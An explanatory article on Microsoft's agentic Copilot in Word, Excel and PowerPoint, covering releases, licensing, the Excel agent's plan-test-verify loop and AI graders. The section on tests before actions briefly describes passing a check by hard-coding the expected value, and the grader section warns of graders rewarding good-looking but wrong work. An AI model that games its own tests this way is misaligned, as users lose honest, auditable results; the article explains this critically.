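# Microsoft's agentic Copilot features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

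## What Microsoft released, and when

Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, and one version of it works inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. At first that version mainly answered questions in a pane beside the open file, and the user made any changes. It can now carry out a single request in many steps while the user watches, adding worksheets, writing formulas, reorganising a report or restyling slides. Microsoft began testing these features with customers in September 2025 and made them the default in all three programs on 22 April 2026. Many users can also choose whether Copilot uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

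Microsoft's *Vibe working*, the post that introduced the features, includes a sample request that shows how they differ from chat. The user asks for a loan calculator that works out the monthly payment from an amount, an annual interest rate and a term, and lists the payment, principal, interest and remaining balance for every month. For a $12,000 loan at 6% over two years, an assistant that only chats can reply with the payment, $531.85, or with a formula and directions for laying out the table. The user then has to enter everything into the workbook by hand. This was the normal routine in September 2025, when Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Chat Arrives in Microsoft 365 Apps* (2025) praised the new side-by-side chat for making it easy to take a question out of a file and bring the answer back.

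With the newer features, the same request should produce a working sheet. Copilot sets up cells for the three inputs, writes a payment formula that refers to them and fills in 24 monthly rows. The first row splits the payment into $60 of interest and $471.85 of principal, which leaves a balance of $11,528.15. If Copilot has done this correctly, every row recalculates when the user changes the rate to 7%.

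The model is the trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that reads the request and works out what to do. On its own, a model only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it context and tools and carries out its actions. Each action the model requests, such as reading a range of cells or running code, is a tool call. An agent is a model connected to tools in this way. It acts, looks at the result and acts again until it judges the task done. A chat answer about loans may need no tool calls, but the finished sheet takes a series of them, which the next section describes step by step.

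Users decide how much freedom the agent has by picking a mode. In its help page for Excel, Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, the company describes three:

- In edit mode, the default, Copilot changes the open workbook directly and then checks whether the outcome matches the request. The user can follow its reasoning in the pane and stop it at any time.
- In plan mode, Copilot first draws up a plan, and the user reviews and confirms the approach before any editing starts.
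- In chat mode, Copilot analyses the data and answers in the pane but leaves the workbook alone, much as the older assistant did.

Excel has all three modes on Windows, Mac and the web. On Android it has only chat mode, and Microsoft is still rolling out edit mode on iPhone and iPad.

Many requests also depend on material outside the open file. In one of Microsoft's early sample prompts for Word, the user asks Copilot to update a monthly report with the latest numbers from an email. Microsoft supplies this context through Work IQ, which draws on a user's emails, meetings, chats and files. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) argued on Microsoft's behalf that picking out what matters for a task is harder than getting access to the data. The first general release in Excel did not include Work IQ. Copilot in Excel began to draw on it automatically in March 2026, according to futurework.blog's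 *Copilot News Roundup* (2026).

### From preview to default

Microsoft first released the editing features under the name Agent Mode. The preview opened on 29 September 2025, the day Microsoft (2025) notified administrators about Agent Mode in Excel. The preview was offered through Frontier, the company's early-access programme, and at first covered only the web versions of Excel and Word. In Excel, the agent used OpenAI's reasoning models.

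The preview expanded in November, around Microsoft's Ignite conference. Microsoft (2025) reported in that month's Excel update that Agent Mode had reached Excel for Windows and gained web search and support for Anthropic's models. PowerPoint joined the preview at the same time, with what Microsoft described in a November post as the first version of Agent Mode for presentations.

Microsoft made the features generally available, meaning released to all eligible customers, one app at a time, starting with Excel for the web in December 2025. In *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on Excel for Web*, it listed eight languages and promised the desktop versions for January. The Windows version followed on 27 January 2026, with the Mac version due within days, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (January 2026)* (2026). At this stage, users still had to switch on Agent Mode from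 a Tools menu.

On 9 March 2026 Microsoft announced wave 3 of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its post, *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026), declared the editing features generally available in Excel and Word, with PowerPoint to follow over the coming months. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Wave 3 announced* reported that Word and Excel had the features on Windows, the web and the Mac, while PowerPoint was starting on the web. Microsoft also dropped the name Agent Mode, writing that it had become clear that "this isn't a separate mode at all". According to Excel's help page, however, users now choose between modes, and older articles still use "Agent Mode" for what is now edit mode.

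Microsoft announced general availability across all three programs on 22 April in *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026). Sumit Chauhan, president of Microsoft's Office Product Group, wrote the announcement, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Expanded Copilot Capabilities Inside Office Apps* (2026) noted the next day. It was the fourth announcement of general availability for Excel users in five months, so the phrase alone does not identify the release. With the April release, PowerPoint caught up with Word and Excel, and editing, which had been a menu option in January, became the default experience.

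| App | Preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | September 2025 on the web; November 2025 on Windows | December 2025 on the web; 27 January 2026 on Windows, with the Mac due days later |
| Word | September 2025 on the web | 9 March 2026 on Windows, the web and the Mac |
| PowerPoint | November 2025 | 22 April 2026 |

Chauhan also said this had taken so long because of the underlying models, which Microsoft now says "were not powerful enough to use Copilot to command the applications" when the company first shipped Copilot. Copilot could answer questions about a document but did badly when a user asked it to change it. Models later got better, especially in the year before the release, at following instructions and at making multi-step edits without straying from what the user wanted.

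This is plausible and fits the timing, since Microsoft built the Excel preview on what were then OpenAI's newest reasoning models. But it is Microsoft's account of its own product, and the company published no comparison of older and newer models with it. Better models also probably don't explain all of the improvement. Microsoft kept changing the product around the models during the preview, and in January it reported large gains in task success and reliability for common Excel jobs after adding web search and a choice of models. These posts don't show how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them.

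### Why some accounts give May

Some later descriptions date the release to May 2026, partly because news outlets were still reporting it then. On 7 May, Thairath's *Microsoft Launches Copilot Agentic AI in Office Suite* (2026) presented the features as a new worldwide launch and mentioned switching between Claude and OpenAI's models in its headline. The features and subscriptions it lists match those in Microsoft's announcement of 22 April, so this was the same release.

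The editing features date from 22 April, but the choice of model was still rolling out in May, which lends the May date a little support. futurework.blog summarised a Microsoft notice about a new administrator setting, due from 4 May, that made Anthropic's models available by default in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. An organisation that had not enabled those models could therefore have got the editing features in April and the choice of supplier in May.

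### Who has access

The new experience became the default for people whose employer has bought them a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, an add-on to the ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription, and for subscribers to Microsoft 365 Premium, a plan for individuals. Personal and Family subscribers get the features too, though Microsoft said in January that these plans limit AI use through credits. At that time, Agent Mode in Excel was not yet available to customers in the EU or the UK. Microsoft mentioned no such exception in its April announcement.

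In the autumn of 2025, people whose employer paid for Microsoft 365 but not for the Copilot add-on gained access to Copilot Chat inside the Office apps at no extra charge. Microsoft also notified administrators of new features planned for these users, including Agent Mode, but did not say in its January 2026 update to the notice when Agent Mode would arrive.

In mid-March, the company sent administrators two different notices. Microsoft (2026) told organisations with more than 2,000 users that on 15 April it would remove Copilot from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for everyone without a paid licence. These users kept Copilot in Outlook and in the separate Copilot app. Microsoft told smaller organisations that their unlicensed staff would keep Copilot in the apps under "standard access". Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Changes on May 16, 2026* (2026) explains that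 under standard access, speed, availability and sometimes the depth of features depend on Microsoft's capacity, and that paying users get priority.

Golev (2026), in *Microsoft Is Removing Copilot Chat From Office Apps for Its Enterprise Customers*, compared the two notices and pointed out that two people with identical subscriptions and no Copilot licence would see different products in Word, depending on the size of their employer. Golev also checked seven public Microsoft pages about Copilot at the end of March and found neither the 2,000-user threshold nor the April date on any of them. Microsoft gave no reason for the threshold, but Golev guesses that the company wanted to sell more licences.

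Reports also conflict on when the removal happened. Chris Menard Training reported that on 16 April Microsoft postponed the change to 16 May. But Drexel University told staff in *Copilot Chat change in Office Apps* that Microsoft had removed the button from Word, PowerPoint and Excel on 15 April, and futurework.blog described the removal as done by 24 April. The most likely explanation is that the postponement did not apply to all organisations. Menard's organisation is below the threshold and could see only the notice for smaller organisations, while Drexel was describing what had happened to its own users. For large organisations, 15 April is the better-supported date.

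The split is still in place. Microsoft's current comparison of access with and without a licence states that an unlicensed user's access to Copilot in the apps depends on whether the label under their name is Copilot Chat (Basic) or M365 Copilot (Basic). The first label comes from the notice to large organisations and the second from the notice to small ones, so the first probably marks users who lost Copilot in the apps and the second those who kept it. Golev had taken them for two names for the same thing. Licensed users see a third label, M365 Copilot (Premium), which is unrelated to the Microsoft 365 Premium plan for individuals.

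### The standalone agents and Office in Copilot

Microsoft has sold two other ways of making Office files with AI, and their names invite confusion with edit mode.

The first was a set of standalone agents called Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which worked in Copilot Chat, outside the Office programs. A user could type "@PowerPoint", describe a presentation, and get a new file to refine through further conversation. For detailed changes, the user had to open the file in PowerPoint, where edit mode begins. Microsoft (2025) announced the agents on 18 November 2025 and, after a delay, began their general rollout on 9 February 2026. They appeared only in organisations that had enabled Anthropic's models. An earlier version, Office Agent, had come out alongside Agent Mode in September 2025. It also ran on Anthropic's models, while Agent Mode in Excel used OpenAI's at the time.

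Microsoft is retiring the three agents and expects to finish by the end of December 2026. According to Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026), licensed users can ask Copilot Chat directly for a document, workbook or presentation without calling an agent. Files that the agents made are unaffected, and users can read old conversations but not continue them. It is less clear what unlicensed users will get. In March, Microsoft told large organisations that these users would keep the agents in the Copilot app even as they lost Copilot in Word and Excel, but Topedia Blog describes the replacement only for licensed users.

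The second product, Office in Copilot, became generally available on 17 November 2026 at Microsoft's Ignite conference. Edit mode puts Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, whereas Office in Copilot puts the full editing features of those programs inside the Copilot app. According to Microsoft's monthly summary of new features (2026), users can create and change real Office files there, and the changes sync to the regular programs. Someone who starts a presentation in conversation can now adjust a slide without switching programs, which users of the standalone PowerPoint agent could not do. The launch also fits a larger plan for Copilot, which chief executive Satya Nadella called "the new operating system for work" at the same event, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*.

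## How Copilot edits an Excel workbook

When Copilot edits a workbook, the model does not click through menus as a person would. It writes short programs, the harness runs them inside Excel, and the model gets the results back before it decides on the next step. Microsoft published this design on 29 September 2025, the day the preview opened, in tmobrien's *Building Agent Mode in Excel* (2025), a post that appeared on the company's Excel blog under its author's username. The process runs roughly as follows:

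1. The harness makes a compact summary of the workbook, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, and sends it to the model with the user's request.
2. The model plans how to carry out the task.
3. If the blueprint is not detailed enough, the model requests more of the workbook.
4. The model writes small tests that fix what the next action should produce, and then writes the code for the action itself.
5. The harness runs the code, which changes the workbook.
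6. The model examines the outcome and compares it with what the user asked for. If something is wrong or missing, it revises the plan, reads more of the workbook or tries another approach, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle ends when the system determines that the task is complete or when the user stops it. Nobody has to look at the work before Copilot presents it as finished, so much of the design is meant to catch mistakes before then.

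Microsoft's current help page confirms this outline, and the company's FAQ, *What is Copilot in Excel?*, shortens it to planning, running and verifying.

The plan in step 2 is informal. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal Microsoft research prototype of the Excel agent, which reasons about the request, runs commands that read and edit the spreadsheet, and then summarizes what it found and changed. It is instructed to carry out tasks immediately and has no way to create or store a plan, so any plan it makes exists only in its reasoning. The researchers built a second agent for plan mode because a single agent with both sets of instructions sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still planning.

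### What the model sees of the workbook

A sheet with 50,000 rows and 20 columns has a million cells. A workbook can hold many such sheets, along with charts, formulas that link the sheets, and PivotTables, which regroup and total other data. A model can process only a limited amount at once. According to tmobrien, all the data plus a description of every object would have overwhelmed any model of the time. Even a list of the commands for reading a workbook would have been too much, since Excel has thousands of them.

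The blueprint therefore summarises the sheets' layout, values, objects (such as charts) and formula dependency graph, which maps the cells that each formula draws on. The harness writes tables in Markdown, a simple text format, and complex objects in JSON, a format for labelled and nested data. The dependency graph is particularly useful for edits. Suppose a profit figure on one sheet depends on a tax rate on another, and the user asks Copilot to tidy up the sheet with the tax rate. The graph shows that deleting the tax rate would break the profit figure, even though the user never mentioned that figure.

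Mukul Singh, a Microsoft director of science who helped build the agent, said in Microsoft's 2026 interview *How Excel got agentic* that about three of the papers behind the project dealt only with the best way to represent spreadsheet data. Their purpose, he said, was to make the data concise enough for a model.

The model requests anything else it needs from the harness. If the user wants to know why March looks wrong, for example, the model can request only the March figures and the formulas behind them. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a different spreadsheet agent, which set detailed rules for such requests. That agent has one tool for finding headers or text and another for inspecting small ranges. It can make up to 20 read requests at once but only one edit at a time, and it must not mix reads and edits in one turn. This separation is sensible because an edit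 can change what the next read returns.

Selective reading can also cause the model to miss things. If a sales list has a subtotal typed into row 4,000, and neither the blueprint nor a later request reveals it, the model may well count it as an ordinary sale.

Microsoft has since given the model access to much more than the open workbook. It can now use Work IQ and web search, and import data from other workbooks in Microsoft's online storage or on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) announced several more sources in June, including direct connections to financial data from companies such as Morningstar and PitchBook.

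The same announcement introduced two ways to give Copilot standing instructions. Workbook rules are a sheet inside the workbook that records its conventions for structure, naming and formulas, so they stay with the file. Skills are instructions for recurring jobs, such as closing the books each month, and users can write their own as a text file. Rules and skills add to the material the model has to attend to, and its attention is limited, so choosing what to include is probably harder now than it was in 2025. Microsoft's current help pages for Excel do not mention the blueprint, and its format may have changed.

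### Acting through code

Excel suits this kind of agent because code can control almost all of it. Singh explained that when a user clicks the button that creates a PivotTable, Excel runs perhaps five to ten lines of code. A model can write the same lines, with the same effect. Singh credits the engineers who made Excel fully programmable some 40 years ago, and says that very few of Microsoft's other apps are fully programmable.

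In the tests that Microsoft reported in September 2025, Agent Mode changed workbooks with JavaScript code that called Excel's programming interfaces, the commands that let other programs control it. Microsoft's researchers still use this method. The experimental Excel agent in *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026), an October paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Virginia, edits through Office.js, Microsoft's JavaScript library for Office programs. In April 2026, the Copilot product also became able to run Python, a general programming language, for more advanced analysis and charts. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026), users can ask for Python, and Copilot can also choose it when it seems appropriate.

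Other developers give their agents a short list of actions instead. The Excel agent in *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks in finance, has 19 tools, such as one that edits cells and one that sets a formula. It also works in a cycle, but the benchmark limits it to 15 rounds. Because the list is short, the harness can enforce rules directly, and the one in *MBABench* blocks certain mistakes, including formulas that refer back to themselves. But the agent can do only what the list allows, while an agent that writes its own code can use far more of Excel and go wrong in more ways.

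The model often gets commands wrong. Models learn mostly from public text and code, which contain far more ordinary JavaScript than examples of, say, creating a slicer (a set of buttons that filters a table). Without a reference, a model may call a command that doesn't exist or leave out something the command requires. The full manual is far too long to send with every request, so Microsoft gives the model a compact reference to Excel's functions, its objects and the agent's own specialised tools, which tmobrien calls distilled documentation. To build a PivotTable, for example, the model can take the right command from this reference instead of guessing.

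Written guidance of this kind can substantially improve an agent's accuracy. Gao and colleagues tested their Excel agent on 315 tasks from SpreadsheetBench, a public benchmark for spreadsheet editing. A task counted as correct only if every cell in the answer area matched the reference workbook. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and no standing instructions, the agent got 72.6% of the tasks right. The researchers then had an automated process write instructions by trying other tasks, collecting criticism from an AI grader and revising the text. With the finished instructions and the same model and tools, the agent got 84.7% right. The instructions covered general habits, such as finding the root cause of a problem and checking that the work was complete.

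The experiment shows that an Excel agent can gain 12 percentage points without any change to its model. This is relevant to Microsoft's explanation that Copilot's editing improved because models did, although the experiment did not use the commercial product.

Skills are also written guidance. They may contain scripts, but Microsoft says these run only through the tools Copilot already has. A skill for valuing companies can therefore change how Copilot carries out a valuation, but it cannot let Copilot do anything in Excel that those tools do not allow.

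### Tests before actions

When code calls a command that doesn't exist, it fails with an error message, so the model can detect the problem. Many spreadsheet mistakes produce no error message. According to tmobrien, formulas often return a value despite a subtle mistake, which stays hidden until it has spread into the rest of the analysis.

The following small example is an illustration and does not come from Microsoft. A user has four months of sales and asks Copilot for the total. Copilot puts this in row 6:

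| Row | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | January | 120 |
| 3 | February | 80 |
| 4 | March | 200 |
| 5 | April | 100 |
| 6 | Total | =SUM(B2:B4) |

Cell B6 shows 400 instead of 500 because its formula stops one row too early and leaves out April. Excel gives no error message, since adding up three cells is valid. If the next column calculates each month's share of the total, January gets 30% instead of 24%, and the four shares add up to 125%. Somebody would probably notice the mistake in a table this small, but in a workbook with 40 sheets the wrong total could end up in a forecast.

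Microsoft tries to catch this by having the model write a test before it acts. Here, the test could use code to add up every number under the sales heading, down to the last filled row, giving an expected total of 500. Copilot then enters its formula, Excel calculates it, and the test compares the result in B6, 400, with the expected 500. The test fails, so the model rechecks the formula, extends the range to B5 and reruns the test, which passes.

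The test works only because it calculates 500 independently of the formula. If the model wrongly treated row 4 as the end of the data from the start, it might build that error into both the formula and the test, and both would give 400. The test also wouldn't help if the user had wanted sales after returns, because the formula and the test would agree on the wrong quantity. Tests like this are best at catching mistakes in carrying out a task and much weaker at catching misunderstandings of the task itself.

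There is also a wrong way to pass the test, which is to type the number 500 into B6. According to tmobrien, Agent Mode carries out all its computations on the sheet and does not hard-code values. In the example, this has two practical benefits:

- A user can audit a live formula. Anyone who selects B6 sees which cells it adds up, and a colleague who came across the faulty version could see that the range stops at B4. If Copilot had typed 400, the cell would contain only the number 400, and the colleague would have to redo the sum to discover the mistake.
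- A live formula stays right when the data change. If February's sales turn out to be 90, the formula gives 510, but the typed 500 remains 500.

Such mistakes are hard to spot when the working is missing. *Introducing Excel's new COPILOT function*, an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, looked at a different feature, a worksheet function that puts a model's answer straight into cells. One cell in its example showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, an error of less than 0.1%, so the figure looks reasonable. Every number in the final year had some error. The cells showed only the call to the function, so there was no calculation to trace. The article concluded that Excel's calculation engine somehow had to work together with the language model. Edit mode combines the two by having the model write the formula and Excel do the arithmetic.

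It is hard to judge how much the tests improve accuracy, because tmobrien reports "double-digit accuracy improvements" across Microsoft's evaluations without giving a starting point or saying whether this means per cent or percentage points. The idea is sound, and other agents do something similar. The instructions in *Spreadsheet-RL* tell the agent to inspect its edited cells before stopping, and they include a tool that recalculates the workbook and reads chosen cells back.

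Recalculation probably also explains why Microsoft currently supports editing with Copilot only when Excel is set to calculate automatically. On the manual setting, Excel keeps showing old results until the user recalculates. Copilot could then correct the formula in the example, read B6 again and still find 400. *MBABench* avoids this problem by recalculating all formulas after every edit to a cell.

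Even with these checks, Microsoft advises users to verify whatever Copilot creates and to avoid using it for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, law or medicine. Yet in its June announcement, Microsoft promoted the same product to finance professionals for valuing companies, updating forecasts and closing the books. The two positions are compatible only if a qualified person reviews the workbook afterwards, which live formulas make possible. Since early November 2026, Copilot's reply has also included links to the sheets, ranges and charts it changed, which makes the edits easier to find, according to the release notes (Microsoft, 2026).

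### AI graders and interchangeable models

The tests check single steps while Copilot is working for a user. To judge whether the product as a whole is improving, Microsoft also uses AI graders, which are models that assess another model's work. tmobrien writes that the graders are used both in offline evaluation, where developers run an agent on a stored set of tasks, and to measure the experience of real users. They assess whether the agent did what the user intended and whether the output is accurate and verifiable, as well as softer qualities, such as whether the result feels native to Excel.

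Microsoft needs graders because many requests have no single right answer. A script can check whether a total equals 500, but two good household budgets may have no cells in common. Public benchmarks such as SpreadsheetBench, on which Agent Mode scored 57.2% in September 2025, also don't measure much of what users care about. tmobrien writes that SpreadsheetBench leaves out PivotTables, charts and formatting, among other things, and acknowledges that Agent Mode was still weak at formatting and at producing layouts good enough to present.

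The grader that Gao and colleagues used, for example, receives the original workbook and the agent's finished version. It can run code to examine the cells and formulas, and take screenshots to check the charts and formatting. It then gives a score from 0 to 10 and a written critique, which must cite specific evidence from the file for each strength and weakness.

The researchers also measured how often this grader was right. They collected pairs of workbooks made for the same SpreadsheetBench task, one correct and one faulty according to the benchmark, and had the grader score each workbook separately. Each pair counted for a full point if the correct workbook scored higher, half a point if the two tied and nothing if the faulty one scored higher, so random guessing would get about 50%. The grader got 71.9%. After the researchers tried to improve its instructions, it got 72.8%, an increase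 within the normal variation between runs.

The new instructions did better on workbooks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, where they raised the score from 68.4% to 78.5%. The researchers had picked difficult pairs from GDPval in which the worse workbook looked better on the surface.

The SpreadsheetBench figure barely moved, probably because telling a correct workbook from a faulty one is difficult even for a model that can open both files and run code on them. The researchers suggest instead that the SpreadsheetBench pairs contain mostly coarse differences that the grader could already recognise, but in that case it should have scored well above 72%.

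An imperfect grader can still be useful because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks, so the average score can show that one version of an agent is better than another. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a grader tends to score attractive dashboards higher than correct ones, developers who rely on it will gradually build an agent whose dashboards look good but may be wrong.

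Microsoft can compare its graders' results with other evidence. An earlier version of its help page lists success rates, satisfaction scores, accuracy on benchmark tasks and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. By June 2026, Microsoft was also testing new features on tasks at several levels of complexity before release. It took many of its finance cases from the Financial Modeling Institute, which certifies financial modelers. Its own finance department also used the product and reported where it fell short.

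When a new model comes out, the developers can also use this testing to compare it with the old one on the same tasks. Microsoft separated the part of the system that reasons about the task from the part that reads and changes the workbook, so it could replace the model without rebuilding the rest. In principle, any model that can understand the blueprint and return valid tool calls can do the job.

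Microsoft relied on the models being interchangeable when it added Anthropic's during the preview. In January 2026 users could choose between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, as tmobrien reported in *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop* (2026), and by the end of April newer versions had replaced both. According to the same post, the models have different strengths, with some better at fast, structured problems and others at more open-ended tasks.

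### How long the models took to catch up

The design owes much to research on programming languages that was originally unrelated to spreadsheets. Singh joined the Excel project about two years before the interview. He had previously worked at Microsoft Research on low-resource programming languages, which are so rare that models have seen few examples of them and write them badly. His example is Kusto Query Language, which Microsoft designed for its own databases and which, he says, hardly anyone outside the company uses. To make models better at such languages, researchers give the models hints and documentation and let them try again when their code fails.

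Singh at first doubted that this applied to Excel. The Excel team persuaded him that Excel was another low-resource language, with its own commands and engine, which models hadn't learned. On this view, the distilled documentation and the cycle of running code, checking it and trying again are the standard remedies for such a language.

The team wanted the agent to be able to do anything a user might want to do in Excel. Designers and product managers made videos of how this would look, which Singh says closely resemble today's product. But the best model available at the time, which Singh calls "4.0" (presumably OpenAI's GPT-4o), failed after a couple of tool calls. It could do little more than help a user start a formula. Microsoft had already promised customers a great deal, and there were debates about cutting the project or turning it into something else.

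The turning point was OpenAI's o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Like earlier models, o1 could not complete any of the tasks the team had promised, but it responded better to errors. In one trial, it wrote code to place a PivotTable where there was already data, and Excel returned an error. Earlier models would have repeated the mistake, given up or produced gibberish, but o1 used the error message to try to recover. It could keep going for 20 or 30 tool calls, and the team concluded that it might succeed if it had the right information.

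This story gives some support to Microsoft's claim that it had to wait for better models, since a cycle of acting and checking is useless if the model cannot use the feedback. It also helps explain why the tests are important. The PivotTable error produced a message that o1 could respond to, but the faulty sum in the sales example produces none. A test turns that mistake into an explicit failure, which a model like o1 can then try to correct.

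Checking and retrying take time, and the team at first believed that users would not accept the delay. When it asked customers how long they would wait for a result, they said 30 or 40 seconds, and none would wait more than a minute. The team therefore worked on speed. A model that made three errors and then recovered was too slow, so the model had to avoid the errors. Singh says this problem is still unsolved.

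Then a company called Shortcut released a rival spreadsheet agent that could take 25 minutes over a single request but produced very good results. According to Singh, customers changed their minds within about a week, like people who had asked for faster horses until somebody delivered a car. They started the agent, left and came back later.

This is one person's recollection, without figures on how many customers changed their minds. Still, it suggests a weakness in asking people about a product they have never used. The customers who set a one-minute limit were probably imagining a minute of watching the screen. Once an agent could finish a long job alone, they could do something else in the meantime. Without that limit, Copilot had more time to read the workbook in stages, test each step and try again.

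Singh found that people would wait for a long task in Excel only if they could audit the outcome, so the agent had to show its work and do its calculations on the sheet. He also says that people forgave many flaws in the early versions because the agent occasionally did something they had not thought possible.

The group that built this had only 10 or 11 members, and their roles overlapped. Researchers wrote specifications, developers wrote papers and product managers contributed code. Once the Excel agent was stable, they handed it to the regular Excel team and moved on to PowerPoint, where they redesigned their first version because users disliked it.

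## How Copilot edits Word documents and PowerPoint presentations

After the Excel agent, Singh's group built one for PowerPoint and then one for Word. Singh told Microsoft's interviewer that both followed the same pattern, so they probably also act, check the result and act again. In *PowerPoint*, a recap of a call with Microsoft's PowerPoint product team, Lee (2026) similarly writes that Copilot plans a task, carries it out, reviews it and corrects itself along the way.

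Microsoft has published much less detail about the Word and PowerPoint agents than about the Excel one. It has not explained how Copilot condenses a 90-page report for the model, which commands the model uses to change a paragraph, or whether the model writes tests first. It has also not said whether the model receives an image of the finished slide, which would matter because a text box can hold the right words in the right font and still cover half of a photo. An agent may also be able to do less in Word and PowerPoint, since few Microsoft apps are as programmable as Excel.

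### What Copilot can change in Word

In Word's edit mode, the user can ask Copilot to write a first draft from an outline, notes or another file, or to change existing text. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* suggests asking it to reorganise a section so that the problems, risks and next steps are easier to follow. The user can also select a passage and choose a preset such as Rewrite. According to Microsoft's *Edit content and rewrite*, the user then decides whether the new version replaces the old text or goes below it.

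Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains that Copilot formats its text with Word's built-in styles. A style is a named set of formatting, such as Heading 2, that also identifies a paragraph's role in the document. Word uses the heading styles to build a table of contents. If Copilot just enlarged and bolded ordinary text to make a heading, the heading would look right but be missing from the table of contents.

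In spring 2026 Microsoft extended Copilot to Word's features for reviewing and laying out long documents. *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) announced on 8 April that Copilot could turn on Track Changes, which marks insertions and deletions, and make word-level edits. It could also add and answer comments, insert a table of contents, and manage headers, footers, columns, margins and automatic page numbers. These features started in early access on Windows. Microsoft (2026) told administrators in June that it expected to finish the general release on Windows and Mac by early July.

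The help pages have not all kept up. Microsoft's page on editing in Word has a list of limitations that later announcements partly contradict:

| What the editing page rules out | What Microsoft has announced since |
|---|---|
| Adding or changing comments | Copilot can add, answer and manage comments |
| Turning on Track Changes | Copilot can turn it on |
| Accepting or rejecting tracked changes | Nothing in the June notice |
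| Generating an image and inserting it | A newer help page includes a sample request for this |

According to the same page, a comment may disappear if Copilot changes the paragraph it belongs to. In June, Microsoft wrote that edits preserve the "collaboration history", which suggests that it has fixed the problem. In a document with many comments, it is still safer to count them before and after a large rewrite.

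Some of the newer features are also less useful than they sound. In September 2026 Microsoft made it possible to ask Copilot to move and resize pictures. Office Watch's *Copilot in Word Now Cites Its Sources, Here's How to Use It* (2026) reports that, on the site's one test machine that had the feature, even centring an image or halving its size took much longer than doing it by hand. Office Watch also complained that Microsoft had published no list of the image changes Copilot can make, so users have to find out by trial and error.

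Microsoft has since added features for particular professions. Its October update lists a legal plugin for Word, and in November the company introduced a human resources plugin that drafts documents such as offer letters from approved templates.

### Updating a report from a meeting and a file

Suppose a company is building a warehouse. Its monthly report in Word gives an opening date of 1 September and a cost of $400,000. At a recent meeting, the project team moved the opening to 15 October, provided the building passes a fire inspection. The final budget is $460,000, but an old draft of the budget, for $430,000, is still in the same folder. The project manager opens the report, with Track Changes on, and asks Copilot to update the schedule and costs using the meeting and the budget.

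The manager can give Copilot this material by typing a slash in the prompt and picking the meeting and the budget file from a list, or can describe them in ordinary words and leave Copilot to find them through Work IQ. Hendrich gives an example of the second method, a request for comments on a risk section "based on what came up in last week's review meeting". Copilot then has to identify the meeting and find the relevant remarks. Microsoft has not explained how Work IQ would choose between two budgets with nearly the same name.

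If all goes well, Copilot changes the date in the schedule section, adds the inspection condition, corrects the cost table and updates the summary on the first page. The headings keep their styles, and the manager sees every change marked in the text.

Copilot can also get the edit wrong without showing an error message. It might take $430,000 from the old draft. It might read the right meeting but misunderstand it, for example if somebody proposed 1 October before the team settled on the later date. Or it might correct the cost table and leave $400,000 in the summary. The two figures in a Word report are usually typed separately, so Copilot has to find both, whereas the summary in a well-built workbook would refer to the cell with the cost and update automatically.

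According to Microsoft's release notes of 4 November, administrators can mark up to 100 SharePoint sites (shared online stores for an organisation's files) as authoritative so that these sites rank higher in Copilot Search. This might help with old drafts, but the notes do not cover edits in Word, and the setting would not help when the draft and the final budget are on the same site. The manager is safer picking the final budget by name.

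Work IQ carries a different risk in shared documents, because colleagues might see text that Copilot took from an email only the user can read. When Copilot uses Work IQ in a shared document, it therefore shows the proposed changes in the chat pane and waits for the user to confirm them. In other documents, it edits directly, and the user can undo the changes.

### Source citations

Citations should make a wrong source easier to catch. Microsoft has announced them for Word several times:

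- Microsoft's *Referenced sources are cited in drafted content* (2024), an entry on the company's product roadmap, covers citations in text that Copilot drafts from sources the user has named. It gives August 2025 as the release date.
- In March 2026, Microsoft's list of new features included citations that appear automatically when an answer uses the web or Work IQ, as futurework.blog reported.
- In its September 2026 update, Microsoft again presented citations to web and work sources as new.

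Endicott (2026), in *Copilot in Word finally shows where its answers come from*, thought the citation feature might be the most useful Copilot update of the month. But Office Watch could not find it on any of its test machines in early October, even with early access. Copilot added citations there only on request, and as ordinary text instead of Word footnotes. Both accounts may be right, since Microsoft releases Copilot features to some users in an organisation before the rest.

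A citation also does not prove that a statement is correct. Office Watch warns that the source may be out of date or a superseded draft, or that Copilot may have misread it. In the warehouse report, Copilot could write $430,000 and link to the old budget. A reader who followed the link would find that figure and might accept it, because only the file's name or date would show that the budget was old.

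When a meeting has been misunderstood, a link to the hour-long record still leaves the reader to find the moment when the team agreed on a date. Microsoft is working on a remedy called deep citations. According to Microsoft's *Deep citations in Copilot* (2025), these will link straight to the relevant part of a source, first in Word and PowerPoint files and later in meetings, web pages and PDFs. The feature was still in development on 30 September 2026. Office Watch reported that Microsoft had by then moved the general release from June to November.

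### The PowerPoint version that ignored templates

In PowerPoint, Copilot can add and rewrite slides, reorder sections, turn a list into a timeline, and create or change images. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in PowerPoint* includes a sample request for a chart of sales projections from a spreadsheet and Teams meetings, with the top three takeaways written underneath. Another sample request is to update slides 4 to 6 for a UK audience, which could mean anything from changing the spelling to choosing different examples. The main limitation Microsoft lists is that large or complex presentations "may exceed system limits", but it doesn't specify a maximum number of slides.

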